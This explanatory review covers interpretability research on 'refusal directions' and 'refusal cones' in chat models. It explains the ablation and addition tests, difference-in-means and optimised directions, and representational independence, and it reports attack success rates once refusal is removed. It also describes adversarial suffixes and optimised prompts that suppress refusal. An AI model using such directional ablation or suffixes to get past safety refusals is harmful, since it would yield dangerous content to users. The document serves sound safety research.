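# Refusal concept cones and the revision of the single refusal direction claim

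## The 2024 claim that one direction controls refusal

Refusal is when a chat model, a language model trained to hold conversations, declines a request. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, while still answering harmless ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it, have looked for the part of a model's internal state that refusal depends on. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues found many directions that can control refusal and concluded that it has several mechanisms. How far the second result overturns the first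 depends on what the 2024 experiments tested.

### The residual stream and its directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a running sum of the token's starting values and the output of every layer so far. Layers pass information to each other through it, so a signal must travel along it to get from where the model detects a harmful request to where it outputs the word "Sorry". The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. An activation is the set of values in the vector at one layer and one token while the model runs.

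No single entry of the vector has a privileged meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. Interpretability researchers therefore look at directions, which are vectors of length one in the space of activations. The projection of an activation onto a direction is their dot product, and it measures how strongly the activation expresses that direction. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length, which gives a number between −1 and 1. For the activation (3, 1, 2) and the direction (1, 0, 0), the projection is 3 and the cosine similarity is 3/√14, about 0.80. The same activation's projection onto the direction (0, 1, 0) is 1. The two directions are orthogonal, meaning that they are at right angles and their dot product is zero.

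Much of the field assumes that models represent concepts as directions, an idea called the "linear representation hypothesis". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as lying more or less far along thousands of directions at once, many of which training has tied to features of the input that help with prediction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only for a given model, location inside it, definition of the feature and dataset. A refusal direction is therefore specific to one model and is taken from one layer and token position, using one particular set of requests.

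### How the direction was found

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted in April 2024, Arditi and colleagues explain that they first looked for a refusal circuit, the specific attention heads and neurons that produce refusal. They found its rough outline but learned little from it. They then moved to a higher level of abstraction and hypothesized that many different harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature, which puts the model into a refusing mode. If they were right, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal.

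To get a candidate for the feature, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens that come after the instruction, where the chat format closes the user's turn and opens the model's. For each layer ℓ and each of these token positions i they computed

r(ℓ, i) = μ(ℓ, i) − ν(ℓ, i)

where μ(ℓ, i) is the mean activation on the harmful instructions and ν(ℓ, i) the mean activation on the harmless ones. Scaled to length one, r becomes the difference-in-means (DIM) direction, written r̂.

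Subtracting the means cancels what the two sets share. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), and two harmless ones produce (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 0). The means are (3, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so r is (3, 0, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0, 0). The third entry varies between requests, but its mean is the same in both sets, so it cancels. Any difference between the means remains, including differences unrelated to harmfulness. The harmful instructions came from collections built for safety testing and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and these probably differ in style as well as in harmfulness.

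The procedure yields one candidate per layer and position, so a model with 32 layers and five usable positions would have 160. Arditi and colleagues scored the candidates on separate validation requests and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change in the model's behaviour. Each model ends up with exactly one refusal direction because the selection returns only one, and some of the other candidates may have worked nearly as well.

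### Ablation and addition as tests

Directional ablation removes an activation's component along the chosen direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Ablating r̂ = (1, 0, 0) from x = (3, 1, 2) gives (3, 1, 2) − 3 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 2). The projection onto r̂ is now zero, and the rest of the vector is unchanged. Ablating a direction that does not line up with an axis changes several entries at once. For example, ablating (0.6, 0.8, 0) from x gives (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose projection onto the ablated direction is also zero. Arditi and colleagues applied this operation at every layer and every token so that the model could not represent the direction anywhere. The formula leaves orthogonal directions untouched only at the point where it is applied, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that these directions can influence one another in later layers.

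Activation addition goes the other way:

x′ = x + r

Here the researchers intervened at every token but only at the layer that r came from. With r = (3, 0, 0), the activation (0, 1, 2) becomes (3, 1, 2). The formula adds r at its full length. Since r is μ − ν, adding it to the average harmless activation ν gives the average harmful activation μ.

Researchers read ablation as a test of necessity, because if a model stops refusing harmful requests once the direction is removed, its refusals depended on that direction. They read addition as a test of sufficiency, because if a model starts refusing harmless requests once the direction is added, the direction was enough to produce refusal in those conditions. Neuroscientists reason in the same way when they inhibit a circuit to see whether a behaviour depends on it and activate the circuit to see whether it can drive the behaviour. *Advancements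 in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* notes that redundant circuits complicate both readings.

Neuroscientists have also disagreed about the phrase "necessary and sufficient". Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara wanted to replace it with "indispensable and inducing", as a commentary in The Transmitter recounts. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, answered that geneticists have long used the phrase as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment, without its strict logical meaning. The shorthand is harmless as long as nobody draws logical conclusions from it. In logic, a condition that is necessary and sufficient for refusal would be present in all cases of refusal and no others, which is much more than two successful interventions on a sample of requests establish.

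Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest more guarded wording for a closely related technique, in which researchers overwrite some of a model's activations with activations from another run. Such experiments can show that a component is "necessary to maintain" a behaviour or "sufficient to restore" it, and neither finding implies the other. If either of two components can trigger an output by itself, restoring one brings the output back, but removing one changes nothing because the other still triggers it. If the output needs both components, removing either one stops it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A direction that passes both tests has therefore met a stricter standard than a direction that passes one. When refusals vanish under ablation, that is also evidence against an intact backup that could have produced them without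 the direction, at least for the requests tested.

### What the experiments found

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran the ablation test on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose ten categories include malware, fraud and disinformation. The refusal score is the share of responses that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the safety score is the share that Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 labels safe.

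Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of these requests, and under ablation refusals fell steeply in every model. For Llama 3 8B, Arditi and colleagues report that the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. At least 14 per cent of the ablated model's responses therefore contained neither a stock refusal nor anything the classifier counted as harmful, so the model did not always comply when it stopped refusing.

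Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests in a test set of 100. When asked to list five books on machine learning, the altered Gemma 7B replied that doing so would be unethical and potentially harmful. The researchers had expected this part of the result. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had already raised another model's refusal rate by adding a harmfulness direction, though by only 8 percentage points. Wollschläger and colleagues later confirmed that adding the DIM direction induces refusal in all the models they tested.

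A model broken by the ablation would also fail to refuse, so Arditi and colleagues checked for general damage with four standard benchmarks. Scores barely changed on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). They dropped consistently on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular falsehoods. The researchers noted that some of its questions, such as those on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. That explanation is plausible, and it means that either the direction does more than switch refusal on and off, or refusal overlaps with other kinds of caution.

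Adversarial suffixes are strings of text that make a model answer a harmful request when a user appends them. Arditi and colleagues measured how strongly the activations expressed the refusal direction with such a suffix present, and found that the suffix suppressed it to about the level of harmless requests. This fits the idea that refusal depends on the direction, because the suffix suppressed both without anyone editing the activations. The experiment used only one suffix and one model, the smallest of the thirteen.

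### What the authors claimed and what they conceded

The paper makes the strong claim that a "one-dimensional subspace", the line formed by all multiples of one direction, mediates refusal, and that this direction is "necessary and sufficient" for refusal. The preview post also supports the one-dimensional claim with a plot of the activations along their axes of greatest variation. The first axis alone separated harmful from harmless requests, and beyond a certain layer it matched the difference in means. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when two groups of points lie far apart, the axis of greatest variation tends to run from one group to the other, whether or not the behaviour also depends on further directions.

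Arditi and colleagues are more modest in their discussion of limitations, where they call the work an existence proof, concede that their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best one, and warn that the finding may not carry over to models they did not test. Later evidence suggests that it does carry over to some newer models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies the same kind of ablation to four newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt reduced the refusal rate on 487 test prompts from 93.4 to 7.0 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 60.0 to 8.5 per cent in Qwen3-8B.

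They also left open what the direction means. They called it the refusal direction for convenience, but said it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that a person could name. Their method could hardly have distinguished harm from refusal, because the harmful requests in it were also the refused ones. Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025. According to *Minionese* (2026), they extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it, and showed that a model can still treat a request as harmful internally after an attack has suppressed the refusal. The choice of harmful requests also narrows the 2024 result, because models refuse for lack of ability or information too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds geometrically distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal.

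### Why one working direction need not be the only one

"A single direction controls refusal" can mean that at least one direction controls refusal, or that only one does. Finding such a direction supports the first reading. The second does not follow, even when the direction passes both tests, as a small invented model shows.

Suppose the model refuses whenever the first two entries of its activation add up to more than 3. Harmful requests produce (2, 2, 0), which sums to 4, so the model refuses them. Harmless requests produce (0, 0, 0), so it answers them. Ablating (1, 0, 0) turns the harmful activation into (0, 2, 0), which sums to 2, and the model stops refusing. Adding 4 × (1, 0, 0) to the harmless activation raises the sum to 4, and the model starts refusing. The direction (1, 0, 0) is therefore necessary and sufficient for refusal in the experimental sense. The same is true of (0,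 1, 0), which is orthogonal to it, and of every direction between the two. The DIM method would return only the direction in the middle, and its output would give no sign that the others exist. All of these directions work even though the model has a single rule for refusing.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument about adding vectors to activations. For small changes, the effect of adding v is roughly Jv, where J is the matrix that converts changes in the activation into changes in the model's output. If J sends a vector v₀ to zero, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v, since J(v + v₀) = Jv. A large model usually has many such v₀, and an experimenter cannot determine from the output alone which of the resulting vectors the model uses.

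They also tested the idea on two models and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random orthogonal vector to v made a negligible difference on average. For each trait, they also compared vectors from two extraction methods, which had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 but gave similar scores. These comparisons are less convincing than the algebra, because two vectors that point partly in opposite directions may produce similar scores if neither changes the score much. Refusal was not among the traits, and the argument does not apply to ablation, because removing the component along v + v₀ is a different operation from removing the component along v.

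Finding out whether other directions also control refusal required a direct search, which Arditi and colleagues had not done. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for further directions that pass both tests and found cones of them.

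## How refusal cones are found and how far they extend

Arditi and colleagues computed directions from a model's activations and then tested how each one affected the model's behaviour. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues instead specified how the model should behave when a refusal direction is ablated or added, and then searched for a direction with those effects. They called this method refusal direction optimisation (RDO) and extended it from single directions to cones of directions.

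### The search for a direction

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* defines a refusal direction by two properties. The first, monotonic scaling, means that adding more of the direction to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse. The second, surgical ablation, means that ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless requests.

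To search for such a direction r, they combine three losses, which are numbers that measure how far the model's behaviour is from a goal:

L(r) = λ_abl L_abl(r) + λ_add L_add(r) + λ_ret L_ret(r)

The ablation loss L_abl is small when the model, with r ablated, gives a high probability to text that answers a harmful request. The addition loss L_add is small when the model, with r added, gives a high probability to text that refuses a harmless request. The retention loss L_ret measures how much the ablation changes the model's output probabilities on harmless requests, and it is zero if they don't change. The weights λ set how much each goal counts. The researchers start from a random direction and use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to r that lowers L fastest, while the model stays fixed.

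The addition loss uses only one strength, the length of the original difference-in-means (DIM) vector. The search therefore does not enforce monotonic scaling, and the researchers tested for such scaling afterwards by varying the strength.

The first two losses also need target texts, which Wollschläger and colleagues generated with the DIM direction from the 2024 result. They recorded how the same model answered harmful requests with the direction ablated and how it refused harmless ones with the direction added. The targets are in the model's own style, but they make RDO look for directions that reproduce what the DIM direction does, so it could miss a mechanism that produces a different kind of refusal. The researchers concede that the shared targets may limit how well their directions capture fully distinct mechanisms.

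### How RDO compares with the 2024 method

They compared the two methods on seven models, using the same requests, layer and strength of addition for both. Their main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), a judge model's score for how fully the responses answer harmful test requests. Without intervention, every model scored below 10 on JailbreakBench. The table gives the ASR after ablation and how many points each ablation took off the model's TruthfulQA score.

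| Model | ASR, DIM | ASR, RDO | TruthfulQA drop, DIM | TruthfulQA drop, RDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6 | 79.9 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 76.8 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7 | 80.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.1 | 53.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68.5 | 67.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.2 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.2 | 75.7 | 7.4 | 2.9 |

The two directions remove refusal about equally well, differing by at most 2.3 points. The RDO direction reduces the TruthfulQA drop by about 40 per cent on average, with reductions ranging from a tenth in Qwen 2.5 3B to about 60 per cent in Qwen 2.5 14B. Since it removes about as much refusal with a smaller drop, at least part of the TruthfulQA drop in the 2024 experiments came from the particular direction used. The rest may come from an overlap between refusal and other kinds of caution.

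RDO also helps when the DIM method yields few usable directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one DIM candidate across all layers and token positions could induce refusal while mostly preserving harmless behaviour. With RDO, researchers can choose the layer and use the retention loss to limit side effects there.

### From one direction to a cone

To find out whether many directions control refusal, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for N directions at once. These directions b₁, …, b_N have length one and are orthogonal to one another, and together they define the set

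R_N = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0}, without the zero vector.

The λs here are coefficients, unrelated to the weights in the loss. The set is a refusal cone, or concept cone, if every direction in it has both refusal properties. Its basis vectors b₁ to b_N form its edges, and N is its dimension.

In two dimensions, let b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1). The cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, and the normalised sum (b₁ + b₂)/√2, about (0.71, 0.71), lies in the middle of it. The vector b₁ − b₂ = (1, −1) is in the span of b₁ and b₂ but not in the cone, because the coefficient of b₂ is negative. Adding it would push the model towards refusal along b₁ and away from refusal along b₂, and the two effects might cancel.

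A cone is much smaller than the subspace that contains it because all N coefficients must be non-negative. In five dimensions, only one in 32 of the directions in the subspace belongs to the cone. The definition applies to each direction individually and doesn't specify what happens when someone ablates several together.

The search adjusts all the basis vectors jointly. At each step, the researchers compute the RDO loss for the basis vectors and for directions drawn at random from the cone, change the basis to lower the total, and make its vectors orthogonal again. The random draws are necessary because two basis vectors could each control refusal while the directions between them do not. The researchers compute a separate loss for the basis vectors because these are the cone's edges, where performance tends to degrade first.

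### How far the cones extend

For each finished cone, the researchers drew 256 directions at random, ablated each one separately and recorded the spread of attack success rates. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest sampled directions became much weaker as the dimension grew, even where typical ones still worked.

The dimension of a cone therefore depends on how much degradation one accepts, and the researchers set no threshold. Requiring nearly every sampled direction to work gives fewer dimensions than requiring only a good median. This explains why the researchers report a five-dimensional cone for Gemma 2 2B but also write that the model probably doesn't support more than four dimensions, since its weakest directions fail badly at five.

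Another experiment on Gemma 2 2B supports the lower figure. The researchers ablated several sampled directions in turn and kept the highest-scoring response to each request. That score rose as the cone's dimension increased to four, then levelled off. They take the plateau as a sign that the model has no larger cone, but the search may have failed to find one.

Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the cones of larger models stayed more effective as the cone dimension increased. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream, with 5,120 entries in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B model, allows more orthogonal directions that control refusal. This is plausible, but four models from one family are weak evidence. The smallest model was also harder to influence with a single direction, the best of which reached an ASR of only about 54.

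Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reran the cone search on Qwen 2.5 7B and three reasoning models from the newer Qwen 3 family, using different test requests and removing all of a cone's directions together. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the attack success rate was 67 per cent with one direction and 72 per cent with five, a difference about as large as the measurement error. In Qwen 3 8B, it was 23 per cent with one and 34 per cent with five. These two models are almost the same size, so size alone doesn't predict how well the method works.

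In Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments on Qwen 2.5 models, inducing refusal was easier than removing it. Most sampled directions made the models refuse harmless requests when added to their activations, even in cones where ablating many of the directions failed to remove refusal. Winninger got a different result with five directions he extracted from Qwen 3 8B, using his own method based on a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests. Only the first clearly induced refusal. The second soon made the model produce nonsense, and the other three had little or no effect. Unlike the addition loss, his method did not select directions for their ability to induce refusal, and he acknowledges that his implementation may be at fault.

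### What a single readout would produce

Do these cones show that refusal has several mechanisms? An invented model with only one mechanism helps to answer this. Suppose that refusal depends on a single number, the dot product w·x, where x is the activation and w is the normalised sum of n orthogonal directions:

w = (b₁ + … + b_n)/√n

The model is more likely to refuse when this number, which we can call the readout, is larger. The small model in the previous section, which refused when two entries added up to more than 3, is the case n = 2.

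Adding a direction r at strength α raises the readout by α(w·r). Every direction in the cone of b₁ to b_n has a positive w·r, so adding it induces refusal, and adding it at greater strength induces more. The effect is weakest at the edges, where w·bᵢ = 1/√n. With four dimensions, an edge has half the effect of w, so it needs twice the strength to match it. A model with one mechanism therefore has an n-dimensional cone under addition. This is an extreme case of Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that many vectors have the same effect when added, since here all vectors with the same projection onto w are interchangeable.

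Ablation is a stricter test. Suppose that a harmful request produces an activation along w, so x = cw. After ablation of r, the readout is

w·x′ = c(1 − (w·r)²)

Ablating w removes the whole readout. Ablating a single basis vector removes only 1/n of it and leaves 1 − 1/n, which is 75 per cent for n = 4. Ablating that vector more strongly cannot remove the rest, because the component along it is already zero.

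Directions inside the cone remove more of the readout than its edges do. A random direction inside the cone removes 82 per cent on average when n = 2 and 71 per cent when n = 5, while an edge removes 50 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. A single readout would thus produce much of what the researchers measured: typical directions keep working as the dimension grows, edges fail first, and refusal is easier to induce than to remove.

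In one side experiment, they trained a direction for Llama 3 8B with the addition loss but without the ablation loss. Ablating that direction gave an ASR of only about 20, compared with more than 80 for directions trained with a balance of both losses. This also fits the invented model, where a direction needs only a positive projection onto w to induce refusal but must lie close to w for ablating it to remove most of the refusal.

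Later experiments on real models support the same conclusion. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one direction is enough to control safety refusals in two models, although several distinct directions work about equally well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that adding the direction for any category of refusal leads to the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), while ablation shows that several components remain.

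Testing a cone only by addition therefore provides no evidence of several mechanisms. Success under ablation is better evidence, but its strength depends on how much of the readout refusal requires. For any activation x, not only one along w, the shares of the readout that the n basis vectors remove add up to 100 per cent, so they cannot each remove most of it. Each could still stop refusal if losing a small share were enough. With five dimensions, refusals would have to disappear after the readout lost about a fifth of its value. A model could have such a narrow margin, but its refusals would be fragile.

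The invented model also leaves some findings unexplained. It has one layer, but the researchers ablated at every layer of a real network, where removing one direction early can weaken an orthogonal one later. Ablating an edge could then remove much more than its share. The model also doesn't explain why larger networks should have larger cones, or why sampling several directions from a cone can help. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B and kept the best response to each request. With few samples, this scored higher than ablating one RDO direction and keeping the best of the same number of randomly varied responses. They conclude that different directions capture complementary aspects of refusal. If refusal depended on one readout and the RDO direction matched w, the other directions should add nothing. However, the advantage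 disappeared with more samples, and the RDO direction may not match w exactly.

### Cones for truth

If cones arise so easily, they should exist for other behaviours too. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to simple factual statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", from three datasets on cities, chemical symbols and animal classification. The researchers asked two Gemma 2 and three Qwen 2.5 models whether each statement was true, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. They searched for directions that make a model answer "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true statements when ablated, with little effect on its responses to unrelated instructions.

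They then ablated 64 directions sampled from each cone and measured how often a correct answer became wrong. The table gives the average switching rate in per cent.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
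| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

As with refusal, the larger models did better. The results also depend heavily on the search, as the row for Qwen 2.5 3B shows. Its four-dimensional cone reached 78.9 per cent and contains many two-dimensional cones, so the search very probably missed a two-dimensional cone that does much better than the one it found, which reached 45.1 per cent. This is a reason for caution about the plateau in Gemma 2 2B as well.

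Yu and colleagues suggest that the directions correspond to different components of factual reasoning, such as certainty or particular subjects, but they found no meaningful labels for them. Their design allows a simpler explanation. The model can answer only "Yes" or "No", so its output depends on one number, the difference between its scores for the two answers, and a partial ablation flips the answer as soon as this number crosses zero. This is close to a real case of the single readout. A direction that only made the model more inclined to agree would also pass both tests. The researchers got similar results with "true" and "false", so the effect is not tied to particular words, but a general tendency to agree could still explain it.

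They also report that only the first basis vector of each cone has any similarity to the DIM direction for truth, and they infer that DIM captures just one facet of truth. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities of the other vectors are around 10⁻⁹. Unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have similarities of 0.01 or 0.02, so the search almost certainly forced these vectors to be orthogonal to DIM. If so, the near-zero similarities result from the method and are not evidence of how the model represents truth.

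Measurements made without intervening on the model suggest that truth can be nearly one-dimensional. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested how well a single axis in Qwen 2.5 1.5B separates true from false statements. For common facts that the model knows, a true statement scored higher than a false one 93.8 per cent of the time, against 98.9 per cent for a classifier that used the whole activation. Adding a second dimension did not improve the separation. On a mixture of more obscure and varied statements, the single axis fell to 63.8 per cent and the classifier to 84.1 per cent, so one axis was not enough. The truth cones were found using simple facts that the models almost always got right, and a single axis works best on such facts.

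Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for sentiment in film reviews. They could not test for a toxicity cone because ablating the DIM direction did not make the model produce toxic text, and without a working direction they had no good targets for the search. In this form, the cone method can extend a working DIM direction but cannot establish whether a behaviour without one has a cone.

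## Whether the directions are separate mechanisms

Two refusal directions belong to separate mechanisms if each influences refusal through its own path in the network. The cone experiments can't establish this because they test each direction by the model's answers, and directions that act through a single readout could produce similar answers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also measured how refusal directions affect one another inside the model.

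### Orthogonal directions can interact

Researchers often take orthogonality as a sign that two directions act independently. If r·v = 0, ablating v from an activation x leaves the projection onto r unchanged:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v) = r·x

This is true at the point of the ablation. But later layers take the altered activation as input, and what they add to it may depend on the part that was removed.

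Two orthogonal directions can be successive steps of one mechanism, even if ablating either one stops refusal and adding either one can cause it. Suppose that r = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0), and that a harmful request produces the activation (2, 0, 1) after the first layer. The second layer adds v multiplied by the projection onto r, which gives (2, 2, 1), and the model refuses whenever the final projection onto v exceeds 1. Ablating r after the first layer gives (0, 0, 1), so the second layer adds nothing, the final projection onto v is 0 instead of 2, and the model doesn't refuse.

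To look for such effects, Wollschläger and colleagues used RDO to find a refusal direction orthogonal to the DIM direction. On 128 harmful instructions, they ablated each direction in turn and measured how strongly the last token's activations expressed the other at every layer. Ablating the new direction weakened the DIM direction in later layers, and ablating DIM weakened the new direction. Tests on two more models, with a different set of harmful requests, also showed a large effect on the DIM direction.

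The researchers used cosine similarity, which depends on the activation's length as well as its projection. Ablating v shortens the activation, which slightly raises its cosine similarity with r. If the activation's cosine similarity with v is 0.3, the rise is about 5 per cent. The researchers measured a fall, so the shortening can't explain their result.

Pan et al. (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, also found that orthogonal safety directions interact. They measured how secondary directions promote or suppress a dominant one and concluded that the secondary directions help shape how the model represents refusal.

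### Representational independence

Since orthogonality was not enough, Wollschläger and colleagues defined a stricter property, representational independence (RepInd). Let x_ℓ be the activation at layer ℓ in a normal run, and x_ℓ[−v] the activation at the same layer when v is ablated throughout the network. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of these layers,

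cos(x_ℓ, r) = cos(x_ℓ[−v], r) and cos(x_ℓ, v) = cos(x_ℓ[−r], v)

The second equation fails in the two-layer example because ablating r reduces the cosine similarity between (2, 2, 1) and v from 2/3 to zero.

To find directions with this property, the researchers added another loss to RDO:

L_ind = average over layers of [cos(x_ℓ, r) − cos(x_ℓ[−v], r)]² + [cos(x_ℓ, v) − cos(x_ℓ[−r], v)]²

This loss is zero if the two directions don't affect each other, and it grows as they interact more. Adding it as a penalty doesn't guarantee that they won't interact, because the search can still produce directions that interact somewhat if they have a stronger effect on refusal. An average over layers can also be small when one layer changes a lot.

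The penalty covers only the first 90 per cent of layers, because the researchers found that applying it too close to the output restricted the model too much. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so the two signals can still mix in the last two or three.

In the paper's main text, the penalty applies at the last token position, but in the appendix it is averaged over the tokens of the harmful instruction. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal mainly at the tokens after the instruction, so if the average leaves those tokens out, the penalty could miss interactions where refusal is strongest. The paper does report a check at the last token in Gemma 2 2B, where the DIM and RepInd directions barely affected each other. Neither version of the penalty covers the tokens the model generates as it answers.

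### The evidence for separate mechanisms

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for five RepInd directions one after another, requiring each to be independent of DIM and the earlier ones. Results varied widely between runs, so they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the one that left the fewest refusals. This selection did not consider independence, so it may have favoured candidates that still interacted slightly with the other directions.

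Ablating any of these directions gave a clearly higher ASR than ablating a random vector, but the rate was lower for directions found later in the search. The researchers suggest that either each new constraint makes the search harder or the model has only a limited number of independent directions. Prompts optimised to lower the expression of the first RepInd direction got past refusal 36 per cent of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. The ASR for the DIM direction was well above that in all seven models, so the first RepInd direction has a real but much weaker effect.

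In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the RepInd direction left DIM almost as strongly expressed as before at the last token of the prompt, yet the model answered harmful requests more often. This rules out the possibility that ablating the direction affects refusal only by weakening DIM later in the model, which orthogonality alone does not rule out. The result is good evidence that the DIM direction does not carry the whole refusal signal.

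Wollschläger and colleagues then ablated several RepInd directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The ASR rose with each additional direction, although the gains became smaller, and it exceeded that of DIM from four directions onward. Ablating several DIM directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. They take this as evidence that the RepInd directions capture different aspects of refusal rather than one mechanism in several forms.

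However, a single readout would also produce a rising ASR. Suppose that four orthogonal directions each carry 20 per cent of the readout. Ablating them cumulatively would remove 20, 40, 60 and then 80 per cent, and more requests would fall below the threshold for refusal each time. The DIM directions from different layers may overlap too much to produce the same increase.

Comparing which requests the model answers after each ablation would be more informative than comparing average ASR, which can't distinguish a shared mechanism from separate ones. If refusal depends on one readout, the requests closest to the threshold should tend to get through first, whichever direction is ablated. If one mechanism handles fraud and another handles weapons, each ablation should let through different requests.

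### A shared variable further on

A more basic objection is that RepInd tracks only the two named directions, so both could still influence a third variable that determines whether the model refuses. This is an argument from RepInd's definition, not an experimental result.

Two directions can be inputs to the same refusal decision even if neither influences the projection onto the other at any layer. For example, a model could have directions r = (1, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0) and u = (0, 0, 1). A harmful request produces (2, 2, 0). The next layer adds the projections onto r and v and writes the total along u, which gives (2, 2, 4). The model refuses if the projection onto u exceeds 3. Ablating r leaves (0, 2, 2), so the model stops refusing, but the projection onto v is still 2. Ablating v also stops the refusal and leaves the projection onto r at 2.

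Cosine similarities would change in this example because removing one of a vector's three entries makes it much shorter. In a real model, a single direction usually accounts for a small part of the activation, so the change would be slight and the pair could come close to satisfying RepInd.

RDO trains its directions on shared target texts, which favors directions that lead to the same answers. This makes it more plausible that two directions act through paths that merge in later layers. A direct test would ablate each direction separately and compare the resulting changes in those layers. If the changes pointed the same way, the paths would probably have merged.

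In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found such a merger for refusal vectors added to or subtracted from the activations. They compared the DIM vector with two vectors learned from example responses, all applied at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 3B. For each vector, they identified which connections between parts of the network carry its effect to the output. About a tenth of the connections could recover 85 per cent of the DIM vector's effect.

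The sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90 per cent, although the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. The set found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while a random set twice as large carried less than a tenth of it. This is strong evidence that different refusal vectors can act through the same later mechanisms. It doesn't show whether RepInd directions do so too, because Cheng and colleagues tested none and did not use directional ablation to compare the circuits. Their vectors were also not orthogonal, so part of the overlap may come from a shared component.

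Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, asked whether refusal has separate circuits or two detectors that feed one shared refusal stage. They tested Gemma 2 9B on harmful requests and on questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" They then ablated sparse autoencoder features associated with each kind of request. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many simpler components.

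At layer 20, ablating the harmfulness features reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent but left refusals of questions about the model at 100 per cent. Ablating the other features reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35 per cent, mostly by replacing formal refusals with evasive answers, and reduced refusals of harmful requests only to 95 per cent.

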